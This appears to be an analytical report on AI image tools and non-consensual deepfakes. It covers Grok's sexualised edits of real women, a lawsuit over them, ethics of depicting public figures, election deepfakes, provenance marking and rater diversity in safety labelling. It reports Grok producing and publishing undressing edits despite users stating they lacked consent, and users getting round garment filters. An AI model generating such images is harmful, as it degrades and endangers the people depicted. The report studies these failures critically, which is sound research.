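Al-Khatahtbeh's lawyers argue that the companies made the pictures themselves. "A user prompt is a request for material; it is not the material itself," they write, and Grok published the results from its own account. The companies could answer that users chose the victim and thought up the insults. Both the companies and the users can be responsible, as can a forger and the client who orders the forgery. xAI's terms of service don't help the companies much against Al-Khatahtbeh, who says she never had a Grok account or agreed to the terms.

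She wants either her actual losses or $1,500 to $50,000 per violation, rising to $250,000 because she says the companies acted with malice. She also wants their profits from the pictures, punitive damages and legal fees. The injunction she seeks would make the companies:

- delete every sexually explicit picture of her and stop disclosing them
- keep filters on prompts and finished pictures
- refuse to remove clothing from an identifiable real person
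- take down reported material within 72 hours of written notice
- certify to the court that they have complied.

A critic could object that distress is far too loose a test for abuse. People get upset by unflattering but accurate photographs, fair criticism and jokes that their friends enjoy. If distress were enough, the most sensitive person would set the limit for everyone, and a company couldn't know in advance which edits to refuse. Simpson's conjecture that legal protection makes people readier to take offence would apply here too.

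The objection works against a rule based on distress alone, but Al-Khatahtbeh's case involved more than distress. Strangers altered a photograph of an identifiable woman without her permission, made it sexual, wrote a slur on it and had it published under her own post. Anyone can check those facts without measuring how upset she was. In American courts, a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress also requires outrageous conduct. Her distress is relevant to how much compensation she is owed, but it is weaker evidence of where a company should draw the line.

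The clothing rule in her injunction doesn't depend on distress, but it would stop a user even from removing a coat from a friend's photograph. It would presumably cover her hijab, but only if the court counted a headscarf as clothing, which ChatGPT in effect did not.

### When nobody believes the picture

Few people who saw Grok's replies can have mistaken them for photographs, because the request was usually visible just above. A picture that no one believes may not damage the reputation of the person it shows, but philosophers have offered several explanations of what is still wrong with it.

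In *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020), Carl Öhman points out that most people think it is wrong to make a sexual deepfake of someone without consent but normally permissible to have a sexual fantasy about the same person. Yet a deepfake that the maker never shows anyone seems very similar to a fantasy, since both are unreal and both use the person's likeness without their permission or knowledge. Someone who condemns the deepfake therefore has to find a relevant difference or condemn the fantasy as well.

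A sexual deepfake, unlike a private fantasy, can leak. That risk gives the maker a reason to be careful, but it doesn't explain why a deepfake that never leaks would be wrong. Öhman argues that the two seem alike only when each is considered in isolation. Sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly depict women, and as a social practice they help to degrade women as a group, which private fantasy does not do in the same way.

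Öhman's argument fits the Grok episode well, since 81% of the people in minimal clothing in Bouchaud's sample appeared to be women. It is harder to apply to the Reuters reporter's male colleague. If the reporter's story had been true, the colleague would have been wronged whether or not anyone was degrading men as a group. The argument explains why the practice is worse than the individual pictures added together, but most victims would say they were also wronged personally.

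In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (2021), Adrienne de Ruiter argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not wrong in themselves. She considers whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers and what the maker intended. She thinks the distinctive wrong is using someone's image or voice to show them in a way they would be unwilling to be shown, because image and voice are so closely tied to identity. This wrong remains even when a disclaimer saying "AI-generated" removes the deception.

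De Ruiter's account explains the hijab, the bruises and the swastikas equally well, but it may also cover images that aren't abuse. A mayor would object to most cartoons about potholes, and a vain man would object to an accurate portrait. De Ruiter also considers intention, which helps with the cartoons, but her view still needs some limit on which objections count. An objection to a sexual or threatening portrayal surely counts for more than an objection to an unflattering one.

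Regina Rini and Leah Cohen identify further harms in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022). One is a kind of objectification in which software combines parts of different women into a pliable figure who cannot consent to anything. Another, which they call illocutionary wronging, is forcing someone to say something they would rather not say, such as publicly denying that a sexual video is real.

According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), the British MP Jess Asato condemned the Grok trend on 6 January, and users began requesting pictures of her about five days later. On 12 January she had to post that she hadn't consented. One video turned a television interview she had given into a scene of sexual assault.

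Forcing someone to respond isn't wrong in itself, though. A journalist can legitimately do it by asking an awkward question. It becomes wrong when the person doing it has no good reason to. The argument is also strongest for convincing fakes. Asato had nothing to deny, since nobody thought Grok had filmed a real assault, but she still had to describe the abuse in public to object to it.

In *Deepfake Pornography and the Ethics of Non-Veridical Representations* (2023), Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argue that distributing sexual deepfakes violates a right not to have one's social identity tampered with, but that making them for private use may not be inherently wrong. A company could accept this and still refuse to generate them, because it can't know that a picture will stay private.

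They also consider the dead, and think the wrong depends partly on how long ago the person died. Deepfake Watch describes how, in January, users asked Grok to undress a picture of the body of Renee Good, whom an immigration officer had just shot in Minneapolis. Good could not feel distress or give consent, but her family could still suffer, and a standard that considers only a living subject's feelings would not protect them.

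### What victims describe

Plaintiffs' accounts resemble what researchers have heard elsewhere, though plaintiffs have an incentive to stress their suffering. St. Clair says she is humiliated and afraid of the people who look at the pictures. For *"It's Torture for the Soul"* (2021), Clare McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 victims of image-based sexual abuse in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Many described a break in their lives, isolation from other people and a constant fear that the pictures would reappear. Much of that abuse involved genuine pictures, so the interviews can't establish that obvious fakes do the same damage.

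Survey estimates of how common fakes are vary widely. Asher Flynn and colleagues questioned 6,109 people in the same three countries for *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse* (2022), and 14.1% said someone had made, shared or threatened to share a sexualised altered image of them. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues found a rate of 2.2% among more than 16,000 people in ten countries in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). The earlier survey included threats and all kinds of digital alteration, which probably explains part of the gap. Neither survey covers the period when anyone could make such a picture by replying to a post.

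Some women respond by saying less in public. In a 2017 Amnesty International poll in eight countries, 32% of the women who had experienced online abuse had stopped posting their opinions on certain issues. The poll covered all online abuse, most of it unrelated to altered pictures. But the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub said she had begun to censor herself after a fake sexual video of her circulated in 2018. Users targeted Asato after she criticised them, and police advised Al-Khatahtbeh to make her account private. If women who complain become the next targets, the pictures also discourage complaints, which makes any count of complaints less reliable.

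Children can't easily leave school to get away from classmates who make sexual images of them. In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make nude pictures of more than 20 girls from their clothed photographs, and a juvenile court later put 15 pupils on probation for a year. *In Deep Trouble* (2024), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, found that 15% of high-school students knew of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Many may have heard about the same few pictures, so 15% is not the share of students depicted. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and about 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

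In school cases, the pupil in the picture usually sees the people who made or shared it every day, and it hardly matters whether those people think it's real. The evidence is good enough to conclude that a picture can do harm without deceiving anyone. There is much less evidence about pictures of clothed people, such as the orc or the bruises, because researchers have mostly asked about sexual ones.

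### Which test should a rule use?

Companies could base a rule on nudity, consent, humiliation or whether viewers can identify the person. Each test fails on some of the cases above.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | What it blocks needlessly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudity | Fabricated nudes | Bruises, removed hijabs and, on a narrow reading, bikinis | An adult's nude edit of their own photograph |
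| Consent | Any unwanted edit, if users tell the truth | Users who lie about permission | Removing a stranger from a holiday snap |
| Humiliation | The orc, the slur and the swastikas | Admiring but unwanted sexual pictures | A birthday joke that the friend would enjoy |
| Identifiability | Edits of any recognisable person | Someone whom friends know by a tattoo | Restoring a photograph of a grandparent |

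Nudity is the easiest criterion to check, because a classifier can examine the finished picture without knowing anything about the person. X's January rule extended the criterion to revealing clothing, but users can work around a list of garments, as Grok's one-piece swimsuits show. AI Forensics argues that definitions limited to sexually explicit pictures are too narrow, and gives bikinis and the removal of a Muslim woman's hijab as examples.

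Lack of consent comes closest to what victims object to. OpenAI's 2025 guidance tells users not to edit a real person's image without explicit permission. Taken literally, that rule would also ban brightening a group photograph without everyone's permission, and it would let any politician block satire that edits their image. Most users who lack permission also won't admit it. Reuters' reporters did tell Grok that they lacked permission, and their results are so damning because Grok could have refused on the basis of that statement alone.

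People have a personal complaint about an altered photograph only if they are identifiable in it, but that doesn't make the complaint justified. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) concerns sexually explicit deepfakes of "real and identifiable individuals", so it combines identifiability with sexual content. Humiliation matters too, but a model can't always detect it, and an insulting image may be affectionate teasing between friends.

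A better rule would combine the tests. For a recognisable private person, a company could allow ordinary retouching without proof of consent, but require it for any edit that undresses, sexualises or injures the person or adds a hateful symbol. Users editing pictures of themselves could prove it by taking a live picture with their phone's camera. Some people would reasonably dislike giving a company another scan of their face, and a user could still coerce a partner into posing for the check. Even so, the rule would have stopped nearly all of the Grok pictures described here.

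This rule protects the hijab if the company bases it on what the person chose to cover in the original photograph. It then also protects a turban, a nun's habit and a dress, and the company doesn't have to rank parts of the body. A winter coat would need an exception, which a model with basic common sense could make.

### Abuse that only the target recognises

OpenAI admits that some abuse would be recognisable only to its target, and none of these tests catches it. For example, a man who once followed a woman home in a red car might ask for that car to be added behind her in a photograph. OpenAI's monitor has only the prompt and the picture, which don't show that he followed her.

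Bullies at school can use the same gap. A classmate asks for a picture of a girl eating lunch by herself, and everyone at her table knows why she sits alone in it. Repeated edits can also do damage that no single edit would. Rini and Cohen warn of "panoptic gaslighting", in which someone alters so many records of a person's life that she starts to doubt her own memory. An abusive husband could do this by adding people to family birthday photographs and removing others, and each edit would pass a safety check.

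A company could look for accounts that repeatedly alter the same stranger's face, but this would mean tracking the faces of people who never signed up. It would also flag wedding photographers, who edit many pictures of the same couple. For most of this abuse, the company has to wait for the target to explain what the picture means, so the quality of its reporting channel matters more than that of its filter.

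Such channels have a poor record. In *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined two AI-generated nudes of women who resembled public figures. Meta had automatically removed the picture of an American woman from Facebook because a copy was already in its bank of banned images. When a user reported the picture of an Indian woman on Instagram, Meta closed the report after 48 hours without anyone looking at it. Meta closed the user's appeal the same way, and removed the picture only after the Board took up the case.

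Meta said it had relied on press coverage when it added the American picture to its bank, and the Indian one had received none. The Board pointed out that most victims aren't famous, so the press will never write about them. It also advised Meta to stop calling such pictures "derogatory sexualized photoshop" and to base the rule on lack of consent. Eighteen months later, by St. Clair's account, X told her that the pictures of her broke no rule.

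Banks of banned images can stop a known picture from spreading. StopNCII, a service that X says it uses, turns an intimate picture into a digital fingerprint that platforms can match against uploads. This works for copies of a picture that someone has already identified, but it doesn't stop Grok from making a new edit of the same photograph. StopNCII also accepts only intimate pictures, so the girl at the lunch table couldn't use it.

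Reporting an altered image to a platform would be more useful if the report covered the person as well as the picture. After St. Clair complained again, X promised not to let anyone use or alter images of her without her consent. That is the right remedy, but she says the degrading pictures continued. To keep the promise, the company would have to recognise her face in later uploads, and she could choose whether that was worth the loss of privacy.

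Outsiders also need a way to check whether reports work. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexual images that people make and share on the platform without consent.

Reviewers would sometimes have to believe an explanation they can't verify, and people would abuse that. A landlord could claim that a tenant's joke about his broken boiler contained a private threat. But when a private person reports a picture of themselves, removing it usually takes little away from the maker, who can still joke about the boiler without using the landlord's face.

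## When may a model depict a public figure without consent?

Removing a picture whenever its subject objects is a reasonable rule for private people but a bad one for prime ministers, who could use it to remove every unkind cartoon. At different times, OpenAI has blocked pictures of public figures altogether, allowed them unless the person objected, and allowed them only if the person agreed.

### Block, opt out or opt in

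OpenAI blocked public figures in its DALL-E models, and later described the technical measures meant to stop the models from drawing any of them. PolitiFact reported that in 2024 the company also banned the use of its services for political campaigns. Public figures didn't have to request the block. It covered friendly pictures as well as hostile ones, so a teacher explaining an election couldn't count on getting a picture of the candidates debating. OpenAI also had to decide who counted as a public figure, which is easy for a president but hard for a village mayor.

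In March 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw adult public figures, under the same safeguards as edits to uploaded photographs of people. Anyone who didn't want to appear could opt out, and OpenAI still tried to block photorealistic pictures of public figures under 18. It hoped the change would help with education, history, satire and political speech. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Joanne Jang explained that OpenAI wanted the same rule for everyone and didn't want its staff to judge who was important enough to protect.

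An opt-out requires the person depicted to act. A senator, for example, has to find out that the opt-out exists, then repeat the request to every other company that offers one. In April 2025, an Australian university reported a large number of pictures of public figures and said the country's politicians had either decided against opting out or didn't know they could (UTS, 2025).

The bigger problem is that the politicians who tolerate mockery least have the most reason to opt out. Jang's equal treatment gives a president the same veto as an actor, although the public has far more need to criticise the president. Jang also offered the list to anyone the models can depict, but that is little help to a woman whom the model can draw only from an uploaded photograph, not from her name.

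OpenAI's video app Sora 2, launched in September 2025, used an opt-in system for depicting people. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026), users uploaded a short video of themselves, which OpenAI called a "cameo", and could let other people make videos with it. OpenAI also restricted uploads of images showing realistic people, and its *Sora 2 System Card* listed the use of someone's likeness without consent as a risk. An opt-in suits private people best because it protects them by default, but it allows satire only with the target's consent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, featured in many Sora memes and may have gained from looking like a good sport, but a minister under investigation would have no such reason to take part.

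| Policy | Who has to act | What users lose | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block all public figures | The company, which decides who counts | Satire, news illustration and recent history | OpenAI dropped it in March 2025 |
| Opt-out | The person depicted | Any picture of someone who objects | OpenAI's September 2026 system card doesn't mention it |
| Opt-in | The user, who needs permission | Nearly all unwelcome satire | Ended when the Sora app closed in April 2026 |

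OpenAI's current rules depend more on what a picture does than on who is in it. The OpenAI card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 says that political deepfakes of real people break the company's usage policies, which restrict confusing uses of a person's likeness. Taken literally, the card's category of compromising depictions would also cover much satire, since satirists usually put politicians in compromising positions. Most of the adversarial political prompts in OpenAI's test still led to a safe picture, but the test doesn't show whether those pictures still conveyed the intended joke.

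### Deception, reputation, money and ridicule

A picture of a public figure can wrong someone in several ways, and consent matters more to some of them than to others. Deception mainly wrongs the viewers. If a politician orders a fake photograph of herself comforting flood victims she never met, it misleads voters even though she consented to it. Damage to reputation wrongs the person depicted if the picture implies something false, but a true picture can ruin a career without wronging anyone.

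A company or campaign can also take the commercial value of a famous face. gen-ai.news' *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram* (2026) describes a video that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, posted in November to promote Muse, Meta's AI agent. The video shows a fake Altman on a video call in a furry suit and face paint, dressed as the Muse mascot. Meta used a competitor's face in an advertisement, with no sign that he had agreed or been paid. That is a stronger objection than deception or harm to his reputation, since few viewers would think the call was real and any harm to his reputation is presumably temporary. The objection would be much weaker if a comedian had made the same video.

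An image or video can ridicule a public figure without deceiving anyone or making a profit. In January 2026 Ken Paxton, then seeking the Republican nomination for a Texas seat in the US Senate, posted a partly AI-made video of his rival John Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democrat. The Texas Tribune (2026) groups it with low-tech videos that mock opponents. The video mocks Cornyn as too friendly with Democrats, and the joke works even if everybody knows the two never danced.

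Ridicule of powerful people has the strongest claim to protection, because their decisions bind people who never agreed to them. If officials could also veto unflattering pictures, the people they govern would lose one of the easiest ways to answer back. Officials can easily reply to ridicule, and viewers can reject the opinion in a caricature, which they can't do with a forgery they take for fact. Feinberg's factors also favour the cartoonist, since caricature of officials has high public value and the target chose a job that attracts criticism.

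In 1831 a French court tried the publisher Charles Philipon over a caricature of King Louis-Philippe. Philipon drew the king's head in four stages, each more like a pear than the last, and asked the court which drawing was the crime, but it convicted him anyway. An opt-out list for public figures raises the same difficulty, because developers must decide how closely an image has to resemble a listed person before a filter blocks it.

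This argument applies only to mockery of people with power. It doesn't cover a teenager who is well known from a viral video but governs nobody, or sexual pictures of women in politics, which have nothing to do with how they use their office. Other cases are mixed. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement with a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in the same Texas race, singing a parody of "Favorite Things" in a dress. The target may be Talarico's politics, but a joke that relies on a man in a dress can also demean people who aren't candidates.

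### A governor in handcuffs

Fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest spread widely in 2023, and *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) used one as a test image. Suppose newspapers have reported that a governor gave road contracts to a donor, but nobody has charged the governor with a crime, and a user asks for a picture of her in handcuffs.

The picture deceives no one, because it is a drawing labelled "cartoon" and shows traffic cones for handcuffs. It expresses the opinion that the governor belongs in court, which readers can check against the news. A company should let its model draw it. An opt-out rule would still let the governor block the picture, and an opt-in rule would require her consent, which she would surely never give.

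An unlabelled photorealistic image of two officers leading her down the courthouse steps turns the same opinion into a false report. If someone posts it the night before an election, she may not be able to correct it in time. The company can't rely on a label, because the user can crop it out. But it can control how realistic the picture is, so offering the cartoon instead would preserve the criticism and remove most of the deception. A screenwriter who needs a realistic image can use a fictional governor instead.

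Now suppose the governor's opponent puts the realistic picture in a television advertisement, with "created with AI" in small print. The label means fewer viewers will be fooled, though some won't read it. The opponent gains votes from the picture and can pay to show it repeatedly to people who didn't choose to watch it. But a named sponsor is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous account, and attacking an incumbent's record is what campaigns are for. If the narrator says "She should be in handcuffs", that is an opinion, but "she was arrested on Tuesday" is a lie even with the label. A company has good reason to refuse the realistic picture and allow the cartoon in the same advertisement. Midjourney would refuse both, because it bans images for political campaigns.

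### Martin Luther King Jr. and Sora

Sora 2 let users depict historical figures without a cameo, which dead people can't record. In October 2025, users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. using racist language, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) describes one in which he swears during the "I Have a Dream" speech. Fortune (2025) reported that his daughter Bernice King had objected to "demeaning, disjointed" uses of his image. Users also made videos of the actor Robin Williams and the physicist Stephen Hawking, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025).

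On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that OpenAI had paused depictions of him at the estate's request while strengthening its safeguards. Graves (2025), in *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, quotes the joint statement, which acknowledges "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but says public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likeness is used. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* adds that representatives of other historical figures could ask for the same treatment.

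The pause was easy to defend, since King can't reply, holds no power, and spent his life opposing what the videos made him say. Feinberg thought that some of a person's interests, including reputation, survive death, and on that view the videos may have harmed King himself. The videos also demeaned Black people generally, which would be objectionable even if King's family had found them funny.

The principle in the statement is much broader than the case required. If families control how a dead person appears, a dictator's grandchildren can block pictures of his crimes, and a murdered dissident with no surviving relatives gets no protection. A documentary-maker who wants to re-create King's 1963 arrest in Birmingham would need permission from an estate that also has a financial interest in his image. OpenAI could have blocked the racist videos under its existing rule against hateful content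 and still allowed such a documentary. Few people think Napoleon's relatives should have a veto, so it would be sensible for any family veto to expire a fixed number of years after death.

When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, it cited growing demand for computing power and a shift towards robotics research rather than the dispute, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. The app closed the next month, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said software developers would lose access on 24 September. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company may bring Sora back. If it does, it will have to decide again what families may veto.

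### The 2026 midterm elections

Political advertisers spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a Nieman Lab article citing Poynter. The multiple is so large partly because spending in 2024 was close to zero.

By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, backed by $137 million in spending. More than 70% didn't disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Republican campaigns and political action committees produced 81% of the videos and accounted for 88% of the spending. Travis Ridout, who helps run the project, attributes this to the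 party's more favourable view of AI.

The 70% figure counts videos without an AI label, whether or not they are deceptive. The 220 videos range from a generated handshake that replaces stock footage to a Paxton advertisement in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives an invented speech about God and gender. The share of all AI-made advertisements without a label could also be higher than 70%, because the researchers found videos partly by searching for AI disclaimers, which favours labelled ones (Wesleyan Media Project, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). They also rely on news reports and their own viewing, so they describe their total as an undercount.

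In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) examined websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content increased, and campaigns often failed to disclose it. Challengers produced more of it than incumbents did. A ban on AI in campaigns might therefore hurt challengers more, although much of this content was ordinary campaign text rather than mockery.

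### Do the pictures change beliefs or votes?

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral wrong. Some first read a warning that the video was fake, but the confession could still influence them. A label on the picture of the governor in handcuffs may therefore not fully undo the suggestion that she is a criminal.

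PsyPost describes an experiment with deepfakes of politicians in two countries. Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine material, but the videos still damaged the politicians' reputations. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* tested a fake witness who accused somebody else of a crime, and found that adding reasons to distrust the witness didn't make a warning more effective.

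Labels seem to help people remember what was fake. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* summarises a study in which participants watched labelled videos of Joe Biden, some real and some fake. They later correctly identified 93.8% of the fake statements but only 84.2% of the genuine ones. They were more inclined to doubt a real video than to trust a fake one, which could help a politician deny something he really said.

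These experiments measured memories and impressions, not votes, and watching a single video in a study differs greatly from living through months of campaigning. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change how people feel about one candidate. They also mention a candidate for mayor in Louisiana who partly blamed a deepfake advertisement for his defeat, but a losing candidate's explanation isn't strong evidence. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that these advertisements can hurt their sponsors, partly because Americans distrust AI.

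There is reasonable evidence that a fake can damage someone's reputation without fooling anyone, but very little that fakes have decided elections. This supports caution with realistic pictures that imply a crime, but not a refusal to draw politicians.

### Marking pictures instead of refusing them

A company can supply a picture and still give viewers a way to learn that AI made it, by adding provenance data. OpenAI uses two kinds, C2PA metadata and SynthID. C2PA metadata is a signed record attached to the file that can identify which tool made or edited the picture. Software can use the signature to detect tampering with the record. SynthID, developed by Google DeepMind, makes tiny changes to the picture itself that people can't see but a detector can recognise.

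A screenshot creates a new file without the C2PA record, and websites often strip metadata from uploads. A watermark normally survives a screenshot, but heavy editing can weaken it, and a viewer needs access to the right detector. OpenAI combines the two methods because they fail in different ways, and says that there is "no single solution". Neither helps with pictures from an open-weight model whose user has turned marking off, so a missing mark doesn't show that a picture is real.

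A mark doesn't show that a picture is misleading, either. A newspaper might use an AI tool to sharpen a genuine photograph of the governor's arrest, and she could point to the metadata and call the photograph fake. Someone could also mislead people without AI, by posting a real photograph of another woman's arrest under the governor's name.

Hidden marks also work slowly unless websites act on them. A fact-checker might identify the handcuffs picture as fake the next morning, after a voter has scrolled past it on election night and taken the arrest as real. Gueorguieva and colleagues note that Instagram automatically labels pictures made with certain AI tools, but gen-ai.news reports that Wang's video of Altman appeared there without a clear disclosure. A company that relies only on provenance data therefore depends on other companies to warn people in time about realistic fakes of urgent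 news.

A label saying an image is AI-generated can only correct a false belief, even if everyone reads it. Grok's fake assault scene with the MP Jess Asato would have humiliated her just as much if it had been labelled. A label is enough for a cartoon of the governor in traffic-cone handcuffs because, although the cartoon may humiliate her too, voters are entitled to laugh at her conduct in office.

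## Who decides what counts as offensive or harmful?

Voters can judge a labelled cartoon for themselves only if a safety filter allows the model to draw it, and the filter's standards come from people. Typically, a company writes guidelines and pays raters to apply them to sample images. A few raters mark each image as safe or unsafe, and the company combines their answers into one label. It then trains a classifier on thousands of these labels, so the raters influence decisions about images they never see.

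### What a majority vote hides

Suppose ten people rate a cartoon of a Romani family outside a bank, and only the three Romani raters see harm in it. A majority vote labels the cartoon safe, and a classifier trained on that label learns nothing from the three who objected.

Averaging the scores isn't much better. On a scale from 0 to 4, three scores of 4 and seven of 0 average 1.2. Eight scores of 1 and two of 2 have the same average, although nobody in that group finds the picture seriously harmful. A measure of overall agreement is misleading too. Only 24 of the 45 possible pairs of raters agree about the cartoon, which looks like confusion, but the three Romani raters all agree with one another and so do the other seven.

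Smaller panels are even less likely to notice the problem. If the company picks five of the ten at random, a majority will see harm only if the panel includes all three Romani raters, which happens about 8% of the time. If it recruits from a population in which 5% of people are Romani, about 77% of five-person panels will have no Romani member.

Quality checks can also remove dissent. *IMPLICIT-Bench* excluded one rater because that person's scores correlated too weakly with everyone else's. The rule is a reasonable way to catch careless work, but it could exclude the only Romani rater on a panel for disagreeing with the others.

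The three objectors may or may not be right. They may recognise the cartoon from a campaign to evict Romani families, in which case they know something the others don't. Or they may dislike a joke about a custom that other Romani people mock too. A company can't distinguish these cases by counting votes, so it needs to ask raters for their reasons.

### DIVE: 30 groups of raters

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of raters matters. For a dataset called DIVE, they recruited people in the United States and Britain and analysed about 32,000 ratings from 637 of them. The raters belonged to 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. The researchers checked for careless raters using plainly harmless pictures, such as one of an Irish dog, so that no one was penalised for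 an unusual opinion about a difficult picture.

Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 pictures, along with their prompts, and rated how harmful each picture was to them and how harmful others would find it. Each picture received about 32 ratings on average, from people in at least 20 of the 30 groups. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had favoured pictures that divided earlier raters, so a random sample of generated pictures would probably have caused less disagreement.

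Demographic groups differed, but only slightly. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher personal harm score than a white rater was 0.57, and the probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Age alone made almost no difference. However, young Black raters agreed with one another noticeably more than with raters outside their group, a pattern that a company would miss if it looked only at age.

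Rastogi and colleagues also simulated the small panels that companies often use. They repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else, and compared the verdicts. Of the 450 pictures in the "bias" category, Black, Latinx and South Asian panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the other panels passed. Those pictures make up only about 6% of a set chosen to be contentious, but a company that used a panel without raters from these groups would miss the same kinds of picture every time.

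The division in DIVE is much less clear-cut than in the Romani example. Most disagreement was between individuals, so a company can't learn what Black people think of a picture by asking one Black employee. The ethnic categories were also broad. "East Asian" included people from the Middle East, so the main results can't show how Middle Eastern raters saw pictures of Middle Eastern people.

A more basic problem is that the form asked how "harmful or offensive" each picture was, so someone who found a picture disgusting and someone who thought it would endanger people could both give it a 4. On average, raters also scored harm to themselves lower (about 1.0 out of 4) than harm to others (about 1.3). A company that asks raters what might upset other people may therefore refuse more requests than a company that asks what upsets the raters themselves.

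Simulating the missing raters didn't work well. When the researchers told a small language model to answer as a member of a given group, its scores correlated at only about 0.23 with that group's real scores. A larger model might do better, but its scores would still be estimates of opinions that the company could collect by asking people.

### PLACES: testing outside the West

Raters can judge only the pictures they are shown, and people in the United States and Britain may never think to ask for a plate of vada pav, an Indian snack. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) had students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab look for failures themselves. After workshops on AI safety, the students wrote prompts for 12 weeks while teachers from their own universities supervised them. Each prompt produced 12 pictures from several unnamed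 models, and the students submitted those they considered harmful and explained why. The dataset has 26,139 submissions.

For about 15% of these, students chose "other" for the type of harm or the way they had elicited it, and explained the problem in their own words. The Nigerian students rarely did this, so the researchers analysed only the comments from Ghana and India. Many described erasure, in which a model replaces something local with something Western or generic. For example, models drew burgers instead of Indian dishes and gave the Hindu goddess Saraswati a guitar instead of a veena.

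Some errors came from the model misreading words. A Ghanaian student asked for "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery", meaning a surgeon from the Ewe people, and got a picture of a white man operating on a sheep. When another student asked for a lawyer asleep in a "Boneshaker" bus, a well-known kind of Ghanaian vehicle, the model drew a bed. A filter for hate or violence would flag neither picture, and a rater who had never heard of the Ewe might think the first one was merely odd.

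Models also added harmful details. Given a prompt for an Indian child playing at a construction site, the model produced pictures of children working there, apparently because the child was Indian. Such pictures could suit a charity's report on child labour, but the prompt was for a child at play.

Students also objected to images that broke customs: black cats crossing a road, a man waving with his left hand, fishermen working on a Tuesday, and a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. These complaints show that local knowledge is a limited guide to harm. Fixing the Ewe surgeon would give users what they asked for and take nothing from anyone, but refusing to draw the choir would favour people who dislike the scene over Christians who might see it as a friendly gesture. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how developers should respond to such conflicts.

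The researchers also tested two text filters, Google's ShieldGemma and Perspective API, on prompts that mixed English with local languages. Mixing languages made the filters less consistent more than it made them lenient. One filter flagged a prompt about serving raw pork in a mosque but passed it when the prompt used the word "masjid". Of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English, 39% passed in their mixed form. But the filters made the opposite mistake almost as often, such as flagging a man holding "igiya", the Hausa word for rope. With Perspective API, 5.3% of all prompts became acceptable when mixed and 5.0% became unacceptable.

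All the participants were students, who are probably younger and more familiar with Western media than other people in their communities. They were also looking for failures, so the dataset shows what can go wrong but not how often.

### Can a detector learn one community's standard?

Xu and colleagues argue that a universal detector will never be enough, because a picture that harms one community may mean nothing to another. Their guidelines for pictures of blind people and of people with dwarfism each list six faults. Researchers with long-standing ties to each community identified the faults, and two disability organisations checked the guidelines.

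They then tested whether AI models could apply these guidelines. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is best.

| Method | Blind people | People with dwarfism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Copying the label of the most similar example | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5, given the guidelines | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, given the guidelines | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Best model shown a few labelled examples | 0.50 | 0.54 |
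| Best model answering yes-or-no questions based on the guidelines | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Best small model with further training | 0.48 | 0.59 |

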